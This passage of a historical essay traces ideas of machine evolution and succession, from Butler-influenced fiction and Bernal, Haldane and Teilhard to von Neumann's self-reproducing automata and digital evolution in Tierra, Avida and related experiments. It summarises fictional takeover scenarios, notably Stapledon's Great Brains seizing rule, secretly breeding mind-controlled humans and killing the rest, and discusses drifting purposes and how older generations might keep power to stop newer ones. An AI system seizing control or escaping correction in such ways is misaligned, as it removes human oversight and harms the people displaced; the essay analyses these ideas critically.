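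Wright starts with the accelerating pace of invention in his own day and extends it into the far future. Machines first stop needing people to service them. Then they reproduce, then they design their own offspring, and in the end humanity dies out. Butler's machines were to be kind to people because they needed them, and most of Wright's plot describes how that need disappears. He presents the outcome as the next stage of evolution, which people could have prevented only by "a war sufficiently disastrous to destroy the world's machinery".

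This is evolution by design. If every machine designs a better successor, the difference between offspring and parents (D in the Price equation) is enough to change the population without any competition. Improvement might also speed up because a better machine may be a better designer, a reason missing from Butler's treatise. But it might not, since a chain of self-designing programs can also decline, as in Harris's model.

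*The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932) describes such a chain step by step. By 2538 machines do all the productive work and live on friendly terms with humans. Invaders from another star then attack with rays that kill every living thing but leave machines unharmed. The machines pool their knowledge in a new machine, F-1, which wrecks its own generators while building F-2. F-2 considers repairing F-1 but decides against it, saying "It is not worth it, my type is better."

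F-2 then tries to make a being of pure force. The first one says it "can exist quite alone" and fires on F-2. F-2 destroys it with a beam from the giant power plant built for the work. The second being sends the invaders home without killing them, but by then only two humans are left.

F-2's destruction of the hostile being is the closest any of these stories comes to selection among machine variants. F-2 makes two variants and keeps the one that behaves well, which is artificial selection with a machine as the breeder. This works only because F-2 can still overpower the first being. It probably could not have overpowered the second, so it was lucky that the second was friendly.

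Campbell's invaders are also blamed for a human decline that was almost complete before they attacked. The story's human population peaks at close to ten billion in 2100 and falls to two million by 2500, a loss of 99.98%, or about 2% a year on average. People have had no productive work to do, and most of them spend their time on games, but Campbell doesn't explain why they stopped replacing themselves.

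### Competition arrives in the 1950s

Butler's own mechanism of machine evolution, in which people breed the machines, appeared in later fiction mainly as a joke. In Laurence Manning's "The Call of the Mech-Men" (1933), alien robots living underground are amused to hear that humans consider themselves the masters of their machines. The robots think machines are evolving while humans do "all work".

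None of these writers imagined, as Marshall did, a population of self-copying machines that differ by accident. They could not have read Marshall, but Darwin's work was available to them. Perhaps it was easier to build a plot around a single great Machine, or a line of ever better ones, than around a population.

Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953) describes a population of machines. Near the end of a long war between East and West, Western engineers build killer robots that repair and manufacture themselves. The robots become too dangerous to approach, so the engineers leave them to reproduce on their own. New types appear, some of which pass for human, and by the end of the story they are making weapons to use against one another. The robots still design their offspring, so variation isn't accidental the way it was in Marshall's machine. But several types reproduce alongside one another,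 and no human decides which of them continue.

Anatoly Dneprov's "Crabs on the Island", published in Russian in 1958, comes closer to a textbook case. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* describes how, in the story, an inventor releases one self-copying metal crab on a desert island and scatters metal for it to use. He wants the crabs to compete until they become formidable weapons. An arms race follows, and a large crab kills him for the metal in his false teeth.

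Dneprov's inventor, like Thomas Ray with Tierra, sets up the environment but does not choose which machines survive in it. He wants fighters, but crabs need metal to make more crabs, so selection favours whatever gets hold of metal, and the inventor is carrying some. A crab can therefore endanger him without hating him or wanting to rule. In *R.U.R.*, by contrast, the trouble starts when robots acquire feelings.

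### Loss or inheritance

The writers disagreed about whether being replaced would be bad. Forster had no doubt that it would. As the city collapses, Vashti and Kuno weep for humanity, "strangled in the garments that he had woven", and above all for what people have done to their muscles and senses. Wright also meant his story as a warning, although he thought the outcome was more or less inevitable.

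Campbell's two last humans take it calmly. One of them, Roal, reasons that life could begin by chance but a machine could not, so life had to come first and build the machine. Now that it has, he says, nature has "removed the parasite that would hold back the machines". He calls humans parasites because they lived first on plants and then on what their machines made. By that standard every animal is a parasite, and the machines seem to be parasites too, since they began with six centuries of human research. Roal's argument also doesn't establish that the purpose of humans was to make machines, only that machines needed humans in order to exist.

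Karinthy's Gulliver goes further than Roal. He accepts that the machines he meets are his superiors and lets them inject some of their brain material into his head. According to HiLobrow's *Radium-Age Robots*, the machines regard organic life as a disease of matter and are pleased that the First World War may finish it off. Karinthy was a satirist writing during that war, and he was surely mocking humans.

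These writers disagree partly because they imagined different machines. Campbell's F-1 becomes conscious in a laboratory, and its successors promise to complete the dreams of the race that made them. Theophrastus imagined machines without consciousness. Someone could consistently welcome the first kind as heirs and dread the second. Neither kind would have satisfied Forster, because he mourned human bodies and the life people lived through them.

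In *Twilight*, Campbell was more specific about what the heirs should inherit. The people in it are still highly intelligent, but the traveller asks for a curious machine to replace them, rather than an intelligent one, because he thinks curiosity made humanity great. In Robert Moore Williams's "Robots Return" (1938), three robots that no longer know their origins travel to Earth to find them and are surprised to learn that humans designed their ancestors.

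## Human-directed evolution toward mechanical minds, from Bernal to Teilhard

While these stories were appearing, a few scientists drew a more hopeful conclusion. If evolution could lead to minds better than human ones, people might direct it and become those minds, or make them on purpose. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil took up this idea late in the twentieth century, but the first detailed versions date from the 1920s.

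J. B. S. Haldane, a biochemist who had fought in the First World War, expanded a 1923 talk to a Cambridge society into *Daedalus; or, Science and the future* (Haldane, 1924). He begins with a battle in which the clouds of smoke looked like the protagonists and the few visible men like their servants. He then recalls Samuel Butler's "even more horrible vision" of man as a parasite of machinery, and asks whether science is leading that way.

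Haldane doubted that anyone would stop scientific research, for much the same reason as Butler. Capitalists protect scientists because research pays, and competing nations will not give up the advantages it brings. But he expected the greatest changes to come from biology. He invents an essay by a student 150 years in the future, who reports that the first child grown outside the womb was born in 1951 and that women now bear fewer than 30% of Britain's children. In the student's account, only a small, carefully selected group become ancestors of the next generation, and each generation produces more first-class music and fewer thieves than the last. Haldane also imagines election placards that read "Vote for Macpherson and a prehensile tail for your great-grandchildren".

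This is artificial selection with humans as both the breeders and the stock. Each generation of voters chooses the traits of the next, so if the first voters breed for obedience, later ones may be less inclined to breed for anything else.

### Bernal's mechanical humans

In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, J. D. Bernal (1929), then in his twenties, thought Haldane's favourite method too slow. *The Man of the Future*, a newspaper report from that December, called the book "briskly dogmatic and provocative". Bernal wrote that breeding might make people as varied as dogs or goldfish, but that flesh and blood would always limit the results. He wanted to alter the body directly. Much as Butler had in "Lucubratio Ebria", he argued that people had been doing this since an ape-like ancestor first used a stone, and that clothes and spectacles had followed. The decisive step would be to put the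 machinery inside the body.

Bernal starts by imagining a physiologist who breaks his neck and has to give up either his body or his life. Surgeons keep his brain alive with fresh blood and attach its nerves to electrical apparatus. If he finds this existence tolerable, other people might choose it as the normal last stage of life. They would spend their first 60 to 120 years in a natural body, with plenty of time for dancing, poetry and love. They would then enter a stage that Bernal compares to a chrysalis, an unpleasant period of surgery followed by retraining. Each person would emerge as a brain in a short, rigid cylinder, with an artificial heart and lungs, eyes that look into telescopes and microscopes, and limbs like a crustacean's.

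Bernal reasoned that if surgeons could connect a nerve to a machine, they could also connect it to another person's brain. He expected groups of brains to stay linked for longer and longer until they worked as a single organism. Each brain would die after perhaps three hundred or a thousand years, but the group would replace it and keep its memories. Later, synthetic parts would gradually replace the brain cells until none of the original material was left. In this version of succession, humans don't hand over to machines at any particular moment, because each stage continues the one before.

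Bernal considers the objection that people could keep their bodies and operate better machines. He grants that the first transformed people might perform worse than healthy ones, although they would still be better off than the dead. But he replies that the natural human constitution must sooner or later limit progress, which makes normal man "an evolutionary dead end". His reply supports linking brains more than it supports discarding bodies. If the limit is how well people think, moving the same brain into a cylinder does little to raise it.

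He also expected people to create artificial life, but said they would not let it "evolve freely except for experimental purposes". He reasoned that evolution is slow and that designers could get what they wanted sooner by improving living material themselves. He did not suggest that free evolution would be dangerous.

Yet Bernal allowed something very like free evolution among his space colonies. He proposed hollow globes about ten miles across, built mostly from asteroids and each housing twenty or thirty thousand people. There would be enough sunlight for a great many, since the Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the sun's energy. A globe would reproduce by building another against its outer surface, and the new globe would separate when it could support itself. As the globes multiplied, they would become less alike and compete for sunlight and the meteoric matter they needed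 to grow, until some colony left the solar system.

If new globes resemble the ones that built them, their population meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. The people inside each globe may plan carefully, but Bernal describes no authority that decides how many globes should exist or which kinds should multiply.

### A divided humanity

Bernal gave his scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance" of coming true. He was less sure that everybody would take part. He pointed out that some fish evolved into land animals but more stayed in the sea. Scientists, technicians and people who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the population, might transform themselves while everyone else enjoyed a comfortable natural life.

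There were two obstacles to this split. Science needed helpers and fresh talent from the whole population, and scientists were emotionally much like other people. Bernal thought both obstacles would weaken as scientific institutions became richer and more independent, especially under a future Soviet government. By the time the rest of humanity noticed that something terrifying had happened, it would be too late to intervene. The transformed people might then reduce the numbers of the others "in self-defense". Or they might settle in space and leave the Earth as a "human zoo", managed so well that its inhabitants would not know they were in one.

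Butler had imagined machines keeping people much as people keep horses and dogs. Bernal's keepers are descended from the same people as the animals in the zoo, so it is misleading to say that humanity directs its own evolution when only a small part of it does. C. S. Lewis made this complaint about such schemes in his novel *That Hideous Strength* (1945), where a character explains that "Man's power over Nature means the power of some men over other men" (quoted in Plough's *The Immortality Delusion*). Bernal was candid about this, and expected the scientists to use psychology to keep the masses docile under the appearance of perfect freedom.

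Bernal also acknowledges how repellent people would find his proposals. He admits to having felt the distaste himself, and advises readers to follow their own desires while accepting that their opponents may be equally right.

### Stapledon's Great Brains

The novelist Olaf Stapledon imagined how such a project might go wrong in *Man Remakes Himself*, a chapter of *Last and First Men* (Stapledon, 1930). Some of the Third Men, a future human species, set out to produce a super-brain. Their first success is twelve feet across, goes mad and dies after four years. A later one fills a concrete turret forty feet wide. Its tissue comes from a human egg, but an electric pump serves as its heart and a chemical factory digests its food. Stapledon later acknowledged Bernal's influence in the preface to *Star Maker*, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Bernal, J D*.

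This Great Brain is intensely curious and has almost no other instincts. People begin to take its advice on social problems because it is good, and the Brain eventually becomes their absolute ruler. After three thousand years it has some ten thousand others built, and the Third Men slip into serving them so gradually that they hardly notice.

The Third Men still have one great advantage, because the Brains depend on them for food and electricity. When the Brains order the slaughter of all useless animals, many of the Third Men rebel and the farmers withhold supplies. But the Brains have secretly been breeding a variety of human whose will they can control from a distance, and they use these slaves to kill everyone else except a few specimens kept for experiments. Like Butler's machines, the Great Brains need human labour, but the humans they keep to provide it cannot refuse.

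Having won, they make no progress with their research. After thousands of years of experiments on the captives, they realise that they understand values poorly because they lack a normal body and the lower parts of the brain. They cannot fix this in themselves, so they design a new species, the Fifth Men, with a full range of emotions under good control. They limit its lifespan to about three thousand years so that it will not mistake itself for "life's final expression". The Fifth Men eventually overthrow and destroy their makers.

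The first experimenters wanted a mind that could discover more than they could, and they succeeded. But they failed to make it care about the other things they cared about, such as art, animals and one another. The Brains discovered what they lacked only because they had kept some captives to study.

### Teilhard's thinking planet

Bernal wondered whether linked minds would merge into one or form many that came into conflict. He thought the distances of space made conflict more likely. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, was certain they would unite. His religious superiors forbade him to publish, so *The Phenomenon of Man* (Teilhard de Chardin, 1955) appeared only after his death.

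Teilhard's central idea is the "noosphere", a layer of thought that surrounds the Earth much as living things do. Most successful groups of animals have split into many species, but humans have remained one because they migrate and intermarry. Their cultures are now converging as communications improve. The Earth's shape helps because people who spread out over a closed surface keep meeting one another. He expected this convergence to end in a unified consciousness, the Omega point, which he connected with God.

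Teilhard de Chardin gives machines a larger place in *The Formation of the Noosphere*, an essay he published in January 1947. He argues that other animals turned their limbs into specialised tools and could not turn them back, while humans made separate tools and kept their hands free. Bernal's plan to build the tools into the body is nearly the reverse of this human approach. Teilhard adds that every new machine depends on existing ones, so all the machines on Earth are becoming "a single, vast, organized mechanism". He singles out electronic computers, which he says spare people tedious mental work and, by making thought faster, prepare "a revolution in the sphere of research".

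Teilhard does not expect computers to replace human minds. The noosphere is "a stupendous thinking machine", but people do the thinking in it. He even welcomes unemployment, because workers who lose their jobs to machines are free to do research. Eliot's Theophrastus had expected the same idleness to make people feeble. Neither shows what people would do with the time.

In the same essay he argues that people now pass on their most important inheritance through teaching, libraries and example. This Lamarckian inheritance could explain why human knowledge accumulates so much faster than genetic change, but it doesn't explain why the result should be a single mind. For that he relies on geometry. He writes that "every cone has an apex", but this assumes that history is shaped like a cone. His argument from the Earth's roundness would also fail once people moved into Bernal's globes.

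### Medawar's attack and a possible defence

The biologist Peter Medawar reviewed the English translation of *The Phenomenon of Man* for the journal *Mind* in January 1961. He calls most of the book nonsense and says of its author that "before deceiving others he has taken great pains to deceive himself". He also raises some precise objections.

Teilhard presented the book as a scientific treatise, but Medawar objects that it uses words such as "energy", "tension" and "force" as metaphors while relying on their authority in physics. For example, it describes consciousness as a form of energy in one place, and elsewhere as a dimension or something made of particles. Teilhard also treats evolution as a climb towards consciousness, although he has to set plants aside and is uneasy about insects. Medawar finds no scientific evidence that evolution has this main direction. He allows that it often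 increases complexity, in that a human egg carries richer genetic instructions than a bacterium. But richer instructions do not amount to a higher degree of consciousness, and without a link between the two, nothing suggests that present minds must culminate in a supreme one.

Other scientists had made milder criticisms. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, quoted in McCall's *With Sir Julian's Blessing*, called Teilhard a mystic first and a scientist second. In a 1960 review, excerpted in Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi complained that people with opposite views could read the book with equal enthusiasm.

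Two points in the biologist Julian Huxley's introduction to the translation could help defend Teilhard. Huxley suggests that complexity may be necessary for mind without causing it, and that Omega is better understood as a new kind of organisation than as a final state. A defender could go further and give up the claim that evolution as a whole has a direction. Unlike natural selection, people have foresight and can learn from one another across the world, so human history might have a direction even if the history of life has none. The growth of worldwide communication supports this more modest view. In *The Humanities in the Electronic Age* (1961), the media theorist Marshall McLuhan was referring to communication when he wrote that Teilhard "correctly defined the major change of our age".

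This defence preserves the observation about networks but not the prophecy, because if the direction of history depends on what people want, it can change when they want something else. Huxley's own hopes depended less on prophecy. In a 1957 essay, he used "transhumanism" for the belief that humanity can transcend itself by realising new possibilities while remaining human. This definition leaves open whether Bernal's brains in cylinders would still count as human.

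### What would keep the purpose steady?

In Butler's treatise, competition between owners drives the improvement of machines. For Bernal and Teilhard, the main driver is purpose, which can produce changes that selection cannot. Bernal notes that nature can only adapt existing parts, as when part of a fish's gut became a swim bladder and then a lung, whereas a designer can start from scratch.

But the designers change too. Suppose each redesign preserved 99% of what the previous generation cared about, and nothing restored the rest. After a hundred redesigns, only about 37% would remain. Keeping 90% would require each redesign to preserve about 99.9%. Purposes can't really be measured in percentages, but small uncorrected losses would add up in this way.

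One possible correction is to keep unaltered people involved. In Bernal's account, scientists recruited from the general population bring ordinary feelings with them, but this works only while science still needs recruits. Another is to let the older generation stop the newer one. Stapledon's Third Men could cut off the Great Brains' food and power, but they waited until the Brains had a replacement for them ready. Teilhard's Omega would be the most reliable correction, since every line of development would end at the same point whatever its course, but Medawar's objections leave little reason to count on it.

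Bernal didn't want human purposes to stay the same. He expected people to alter their bodies without considering the effects on their minds, and later to choose their feelings to suit the task. "Becoming different we desire something new", he wrote, and he doubted that an educated Athenian would consider modern civilisation a worthy result of his own efforts. Haldane likewise held that no values were safe from science, and hoped only that people could adjust their morality to their powers.

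People can welcome such changes without inconsistency, but if each generation chooses only the next step, nobody chooses the long-run result, which may be as unplanned as the one Butler described. Competition could then determine that result. Among Bernal's globes, colonies that wanted to multiply would come to outnumber those that were content as they were, even if the founders of the first globe had cared only about science.

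## The formal case that machines can reproduce and evolve

Marshall's machines, Karinthy's factory and Bernal's globes all produce more of their own kind, but none of these writers explained how a machine could contain everything it needs to make another. An old argument suggested that no machine could. A machine that makes something seems to need a complete plan of the product as well as the equipment to build it, so it must be more complex than whatever it makes, as a lathe is more complex than the screws it cuts. If so, each generation of machines would be simpler than the last unless engineers intervened.

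The mathematician John von Neumann took this objection seriously but noticed that living things contradict it. Organisms produce offspring as complex as themselves, and over many generations some lines have become far more complex. He presented his answer in a 1948 lecture and developed it in later lectures and an unfinished manuscript, which appeared as a book in 1966, nine years after his death. *From Idea to Reality*, a historical survey, says he wanted immensely complex machines that could solve hard problems in science and engineering, and studied reproduction and evolution as a way to build them.

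### A description with two uses

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts. There are about a dozen kinds, including switches, rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, and devices that join or cut other parts. The machine consists of three units:

- A, the constructor, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the floating parts.
- B, the copier, duplicates a description without acting on it.
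- C, the controller, switches A and B on in the right order.

The description is a long chain of parts that works like a punched tape. If φ(X) stands for the description of a machine X, then A builds X whenever it receives φ(X). Von Neumann then supplied the whole machine, A + B + C, with φ(A + B + C), a description of itself. Reproduction takes three steps:

1. C has B copy the description.
2. C has A follow one of the copies, which produces a new A + B + C.
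3. C attaches another copy to the new machine and cuts it loose.

The new machine has its own description and can repeat the process.

Von Neumann's design avoids an infinite regress because φ(A + B + C) describes only the three units and not itself. If the description also had to cover itself, it would have to contain a description of that description, and so on. The offspring gets its description in the third step, from a copy that B made without interpreting it. The argument is not circular either, because von Neumann defined A, B and C to work for any machine X, and only then chose A + B + C as X.

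He also considered having the machine examine itself and copy what it found. But a working machine might react to being examined and change during the process, whereas a description stays fixed. He suspected, too, that a machine trying to work out its own description would run into logical paradoxes.

Living cells use DNA in the same two ways. They read genes to make proteins, and they copy the whole molecule before they divide. Von Neumann worked out this logic five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA. *From Idea to Reality* quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who wrote in 1979 that everything biologists had learned about evolution since 1948 "tends to confirm that von Neumann was right".

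### How a change becomes heritable

Von Neumann next added a device, D, which could be anything, such as a calculator. A machine that carries φ(A + B + C + D) builds offspring that also have a D, so it can do work besides reproducing. Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, call a machine that reproduces and also manufactures other things a "maker-replicator". They note that most people who work on such machines see evolution as a danger to design out, whereas von Neumann wanted machines that could both evolve and manufacture other things.

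Suppose an accident changes one element of the machine. If the change is in D itself, the parent has an altered D, but its offspring has a normal one because A builds from the description. If the change is in the part of the description that specifies D, the offspring has a different device, D′. B copies the altered description too, so later generations also have D′, which makes the change a heritable mutation. A change in the description of A, B or C will usually produce offspring that cannot reproduce, and von Neumann pointed out that most random mutations would be lethal in this way.

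This inheritance is Darwinian, but von Neumann saw no difficulty in adding a device that rewrites the machine's description in response to its experiences, which would make it Lamarckian.

The construction answers the old objection because A can follow any description. If a copying accident turns the parent's description into that of a more complex machine, the parent can build something more complex than itself without any new equipment. The added complexity comes from the accidental change to the description. Building from the description adds none, since a description of a complicated D is already about as complicated as D.

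Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can make only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can make others that are equally complex or more so. He guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of parts but stressed that the number depends on what counts as a part. He also had no satisfactory definition of complexity with which to prove the general claim.

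The threshold for reproduction alone is much lower. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a remark that the ability to build anything is "absurdly overkill" for a machine that only has to copy itself. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) recounts that in 1984 Christopher Langton designed small loops that reproduce on a grid with far simpler structures than von Neumann's. But von Neumann needed the extra machinery to build arbitrary new devices, which Langton's loops cannot do.

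### The version on a grid

The geometry and movement of machines that catch floating parts are awkward to model, so the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested using a grid instead. Von Neumann worked out a version on an endless sheet of square cells. Each cell is in one of 29 states, and at each time step the same rule determines every cell's next state from its current state and those of its four neighbours. A machine is a pattern of states, and it reproduces by setting the cells of an empty area, one after another, to the states in its description. The new machine stays inactive until it is complete, and then a signal from the parent starts it.

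Von Neumann stopped work on this design around 1953, and others finished it. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, credits James Thatcher with completing and simplifying parts of the constructor. Edgar Codd found a version with fewer states per cell but a more complicated constructor, which illustrates von Neumann's point that simpler parts require a larger machine. One machine with its description would cover about 200,000 cells, far too many for the computers of the 1950s. *From Idea to Reality* dates the first working implementation, with some simplifications, to 1995.

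The grid version shows that, given suitable parts, a machine can build any machine somebody can describe in terms of those parts, including itself. It shows less about evolution, which von Neumann listed last among his five main questions and discussed only briefly, partly because he had no clear definition of an "efficient" machine. He noted that offspring could collide as they spread over the grid and that such conflicts might lead to natural selection, but he did not show that selection would produce better machines.

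The proof also leaves out most of what would make a real self-reproducing factory difficult to build. It assumes an unlimited supply of ready-made parts, and the design has no fuel supply or means of repair. Von Neumann admitted that he might have set aside the more important half of the problem, which is how real materials could form such parts. A real factory would have to mine, refine and shape its materials before it could start assembling copies of itself, which is the part he had solved.

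### Numbers that reproduce

In January 1953 Nils Aall Barricelli, a Norwegian-Italian scientist, joined von Neumann's group in Princeton and began running experiments on its new computer at night. Von Neumann had asked how parts that cannot reproduce might form a machine that can. Barricelli instead started with simple things that already reproduce and asked whether they would become complex.

*From Idea to Reality* describes Barricelli's world as a strip of squares, each either empty or occupied by a small whole number. In the first version, which he worked out by hand on graph paper, a 3 copied itself three squares to the right at each step, and a −3 copied itself three squares to the left. If two numbers copied themselves into the same square, a different number appeared there, which served as a mutation. The numbers adapted to their surroundings and then settled into a stable state. Barricelli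 complained that they would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers".

Barricelli's numbers met Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection and evolved, but they did not become more complex. This matters for later arguments about machine evolution because the three conditions are not enough to produce greater complexity.

Barricelli thought evolution required cooperation. He was enthusiastic about the theory that the genes in a cell descend from organisms that once lived separately. He therefore changed the rules so that a number could copy itself only with the help of another number in a particular position nearby. This produced groups of numbers that could reproduce only together, which he called symbioorganisms. Over thousands of generations, one type after another became dominant. Some groups repaired damage, some exchanged numbers with others, and some were parasites.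 When he set successful types against each other, he concluded that evolution had made them better at surviving.

In 1959 and 1960 Barricelli had the symbioorganisms play a simple board game called Tac Tix. Two organisms competing for a square played for it, with sixteen of each organism's numbers serving as its strategy. In several runs, though not all, more of the organisms came to play with some skill, and in at least one run a parasite disrupted the improvement. The strategy is a small-scale equivalent of von Neumann's device D, since it is inherited along with the ability to reproduce. But Barricelli had fixed how numbers became moves, so the organisms could get better at Tac Tix but could not take up any other activity.

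### How parasites arose in Tierra

Programs in Thomas Ray's Tierra both run their instructions and copy them as data, the two uses von Neumann described. Ray says in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) that he designed the first program only to copy itself. It had 80 instructions, in a memory with room for 60,000. It measured its own length, reserved a space of that size, copied itself there and started the copy. Once about 375 of these programs had filled 80% of the memory, the system began deleting programs, usually the oldest and those that made the most errors. Random changes to the memory and occasional copying mistakes supplied the variation.

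A random change to an ordinary computer program nearly always breaks it. To reduce this problem, Ray invented a language with only 32 instructions, in which a program finds a section of code by searching for a matching pattern instead of going to an exact address. He also let programs read and run one another's code, but not overwrite it.

These choices made parasites possible. In Ray's example, a single altered bit in instruction 42 turns the marker for the start of the copying section into the marker for the end of the program. The program then measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those. Its offspring has no copying section, but it can still reproduce if a complete program is nearby, because its search for the missing section finds the neighbour's. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

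Programs of 79 instructions then evolved that resisted the parasites, and so did a 51-instruction parasite that could live alongside one of them. When a parasite ran the copying section of certain other programs, called "hyper-parasites", it began copying them instead of itself. This drove the parasites to extinction. Some descendants of the hyper-parasites shrank to 61 instructions and could reproduce only beside similar programs, and 27-instruction cheats then evolved that exploited this cooperation.

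Ray planned none of these strategies. The programs did not have to be useful to anyone, so they spread if they were good at getting copied, as Marshall had imagined for his machines. But a program that only has to be copied gains little from extra abilities. The University of Delaware's Messenger reports that the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

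### Useful steps in Avida

Avida, a later system of the same general kind, rewards programs for doing more than copying themselves. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to test how a complicated ability evolves. They started each population with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program. Fifteen of the instructions handled copying and the other 35 did nothing. Offspring replaced other programs, so the population stayed within a fixed limit. A program of the original length averaged about 0.2 mutations each time it reproduced.

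Programs received extra running time for performing any of nine logical operations on strings of 32 ones and zeros, with larger rewards for harder operations. The simplest doubled a program's running time, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and gives a one wherever they match. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions, not counting any instructions for copying itself.

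The results depended heavily on which operations earned a reward:

| Operations rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and most of the others (one or two simpler ones left out) | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The last group failed even though its populations tried more programs, about 21.5 million different ones each on average, compared with 12.2 million in the group with all nine rewards. There are more than 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, so blind search had very little chance. With the simpler rewards, programs could keep useful pieces and combine them. EQU evolved at least once in each of the 36 environments that left out one or two of the simpler operations, so no particular one was essential.

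In one lineage, a mutation destroyed a simple operation and cut the program's reproductive success by more than half, but the next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared, which showed that it depended on both mutations.

Critics could say that Lenski and colleagues got EQU because they rewarded intermediate steps toward it. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. This is a good reply about biology, where the question was whether selection can build complex features at all. It helps less with a forecast about machines, which depends on such steps existing outside the laboratory, because in Avida the experimenters supplied them. The experiment falls between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios, since the experimenters decided what to reward but left the programs to compete.

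### Replicators that nobody wrote

Tierra and Avida each started from a hand-written replicator, whereas *Computational Life* started from random programs. Its main experiment began with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. In each round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program, and then separated the halves. The instructions could change any byte in the pair, so a program that happened to copy itself over its partner could spread.

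In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds. To check whether these programs had been there from the start, the researchers stopped 1,000 runs after 128 rounds and found a takeover in only 3. When they removed mutation and fixed the pairings in advance, takeovers occurred in about half of the runs. They concluded that the self-copying programs came mostly from programs modifying themselves and one another.

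Von Neumann was a little too optimistic when he remarked that if one self-reproducing thing ever appeared by accident, "from there on the rules of probability do not apply". When the researchers planted one working replicator among the random programs, it led to a takeover within 128 rounds only 22% of the time. A lone replicator can fail if, for example, it runs second in its pair and its partner overwrites it before it has made any copies.

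The study could recognise replicators only once they had spread. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, a follow-up from the same Google team, developed a test for individual programs. It pairs a program with random partners over five generations, repeats this several times and checks how much of the program survives. They could then count how many programs each method went through before it found its first replicator:

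| How the programs arise | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Programs interacting in pairs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one helpful value added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Letting programs interact produced replicators about six times faster than uniform random sampling, but the best random method was about 53 times faster than interaction. This corrects the earlier conclusion by showing that a replicator can appear without interaction, although it needs interaction to spread. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* mentions that John Koza had earlier found self-copying Lisp programs through random search. The comparison is not entirely even, because the best method used the researchers' knowledge of which bytes a replicator needs. When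 they instead changed 1% of the bytes at each step, with every new value equally likely, the search took 440 million programs.

The choice of programming language matters at least as much. In the version of Forth used in *Computational Life*, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, so they modified the language to allow one of 25 bytes. Replicators spread readily in both versions of SUBLEQ when the researchers planted them, but none arose by chance in billions of executions.

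If a 25-byte replicator has not yet arisen by chance in that setting, these experiments give no reason to expect a factory or a large AI system to start reproducing by accident. Somebody would have to design the first self-reproducing machine, or people would have to keep copying machines, as they did with Butler's engines.

### Why digital evolution levels off

Biologists and computer scientists call evolution open-ended when a population keeps producing new and more complex forms without any apparent limit. Life on Earth seems to have done so for billions of years. Digital populations have usually produced new forms for a while and then slowed down or cycled through the same ones. Von Neumann's design places no upper limit on complexity, but that alone does not make a population evolve toward greater complexity.

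Ray's longest runs, for example, favoured neither long nor short programs and lasted up to 2.86 billion executed instructions. Programs around 80 instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Within another million or two, programs about 400 to 800 instructions long replaced them, and then growth stopped. In one run that favoured large programs, some grew beyond 23,000 instructions with no sign of a limit, but longer programs do not necessarily have new abilities.

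One likely cause is that programs in these worlds have little to do. In Tierra, a longer program takes longer to copy, so extra code must bring a benefit that outweighs the delay, and almost the only way it can do so is by helping the program exploit or resist other programs. Avida gives programs more to do, but it rewards only nine operations. The lineage that Lenski and colleagues followed most closely could eventually perform all nine, after which it could only become more efficient.

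The rules of these worlds are also fixed. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* points out that the programs in *Computational Life* can rewrite one another but cannot change the interpreter that runs them. Barricelli came to see a similar weakness in his own work. In 1987 he proposed that symbioorganisms should be able to evolve structures, such as membranes, that alter their surroundings, so that they would no longer depend on a game he had chosen. Von Neumann's machines could in principle change even their own constructor, because its description is on the tape, but nearly all such changes would leave them unable to reproduce.

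This fragility is a further obstacle, so Ray made his language more tolerant of random changes. He cites Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin's view that the central problem of the field is probably making replicators robust enough to keep gaining complexity.

Digital worlds are also tiny compared with the Earth, and much larger ones might level off later or not at all. *Computational Life* lists the amount of complexity that can arise in such systems as an open question. But size alone is unlikely to be enough. The Avida populations with a reward only for EQU tried about three-quarters more programs than those with all nine rewards, and none of them evolved EQU.

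Technology developed by people has escaped these limits so far. Customers keep wanting new things, so the rewards for new designs don't run out. Engineers invent new kinds of parts and discard most of the designs that wouldn't work before anyone builds them. A language model can now do some of that work too, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code. The machines with the best prospects of open-ended evolution may therefore be those that people want and redesign, as Butler described, rather than the kind von Neumann proved possible, which could reproduce and evolve without people.

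## Cybernetic warnings about learning machines, and replies

While von Neumann was working out how a machine could reproduce, the mathematician Alan Turing was thinking about how one could learn. A learning machine can change a great deal without reproducing. Turing and Norbert Wiener both cited Samuel Butler and took up his warning that machines might gain control, but they expected this to happen through learning, whether or not the machines reproduced.

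### Turing's child machine

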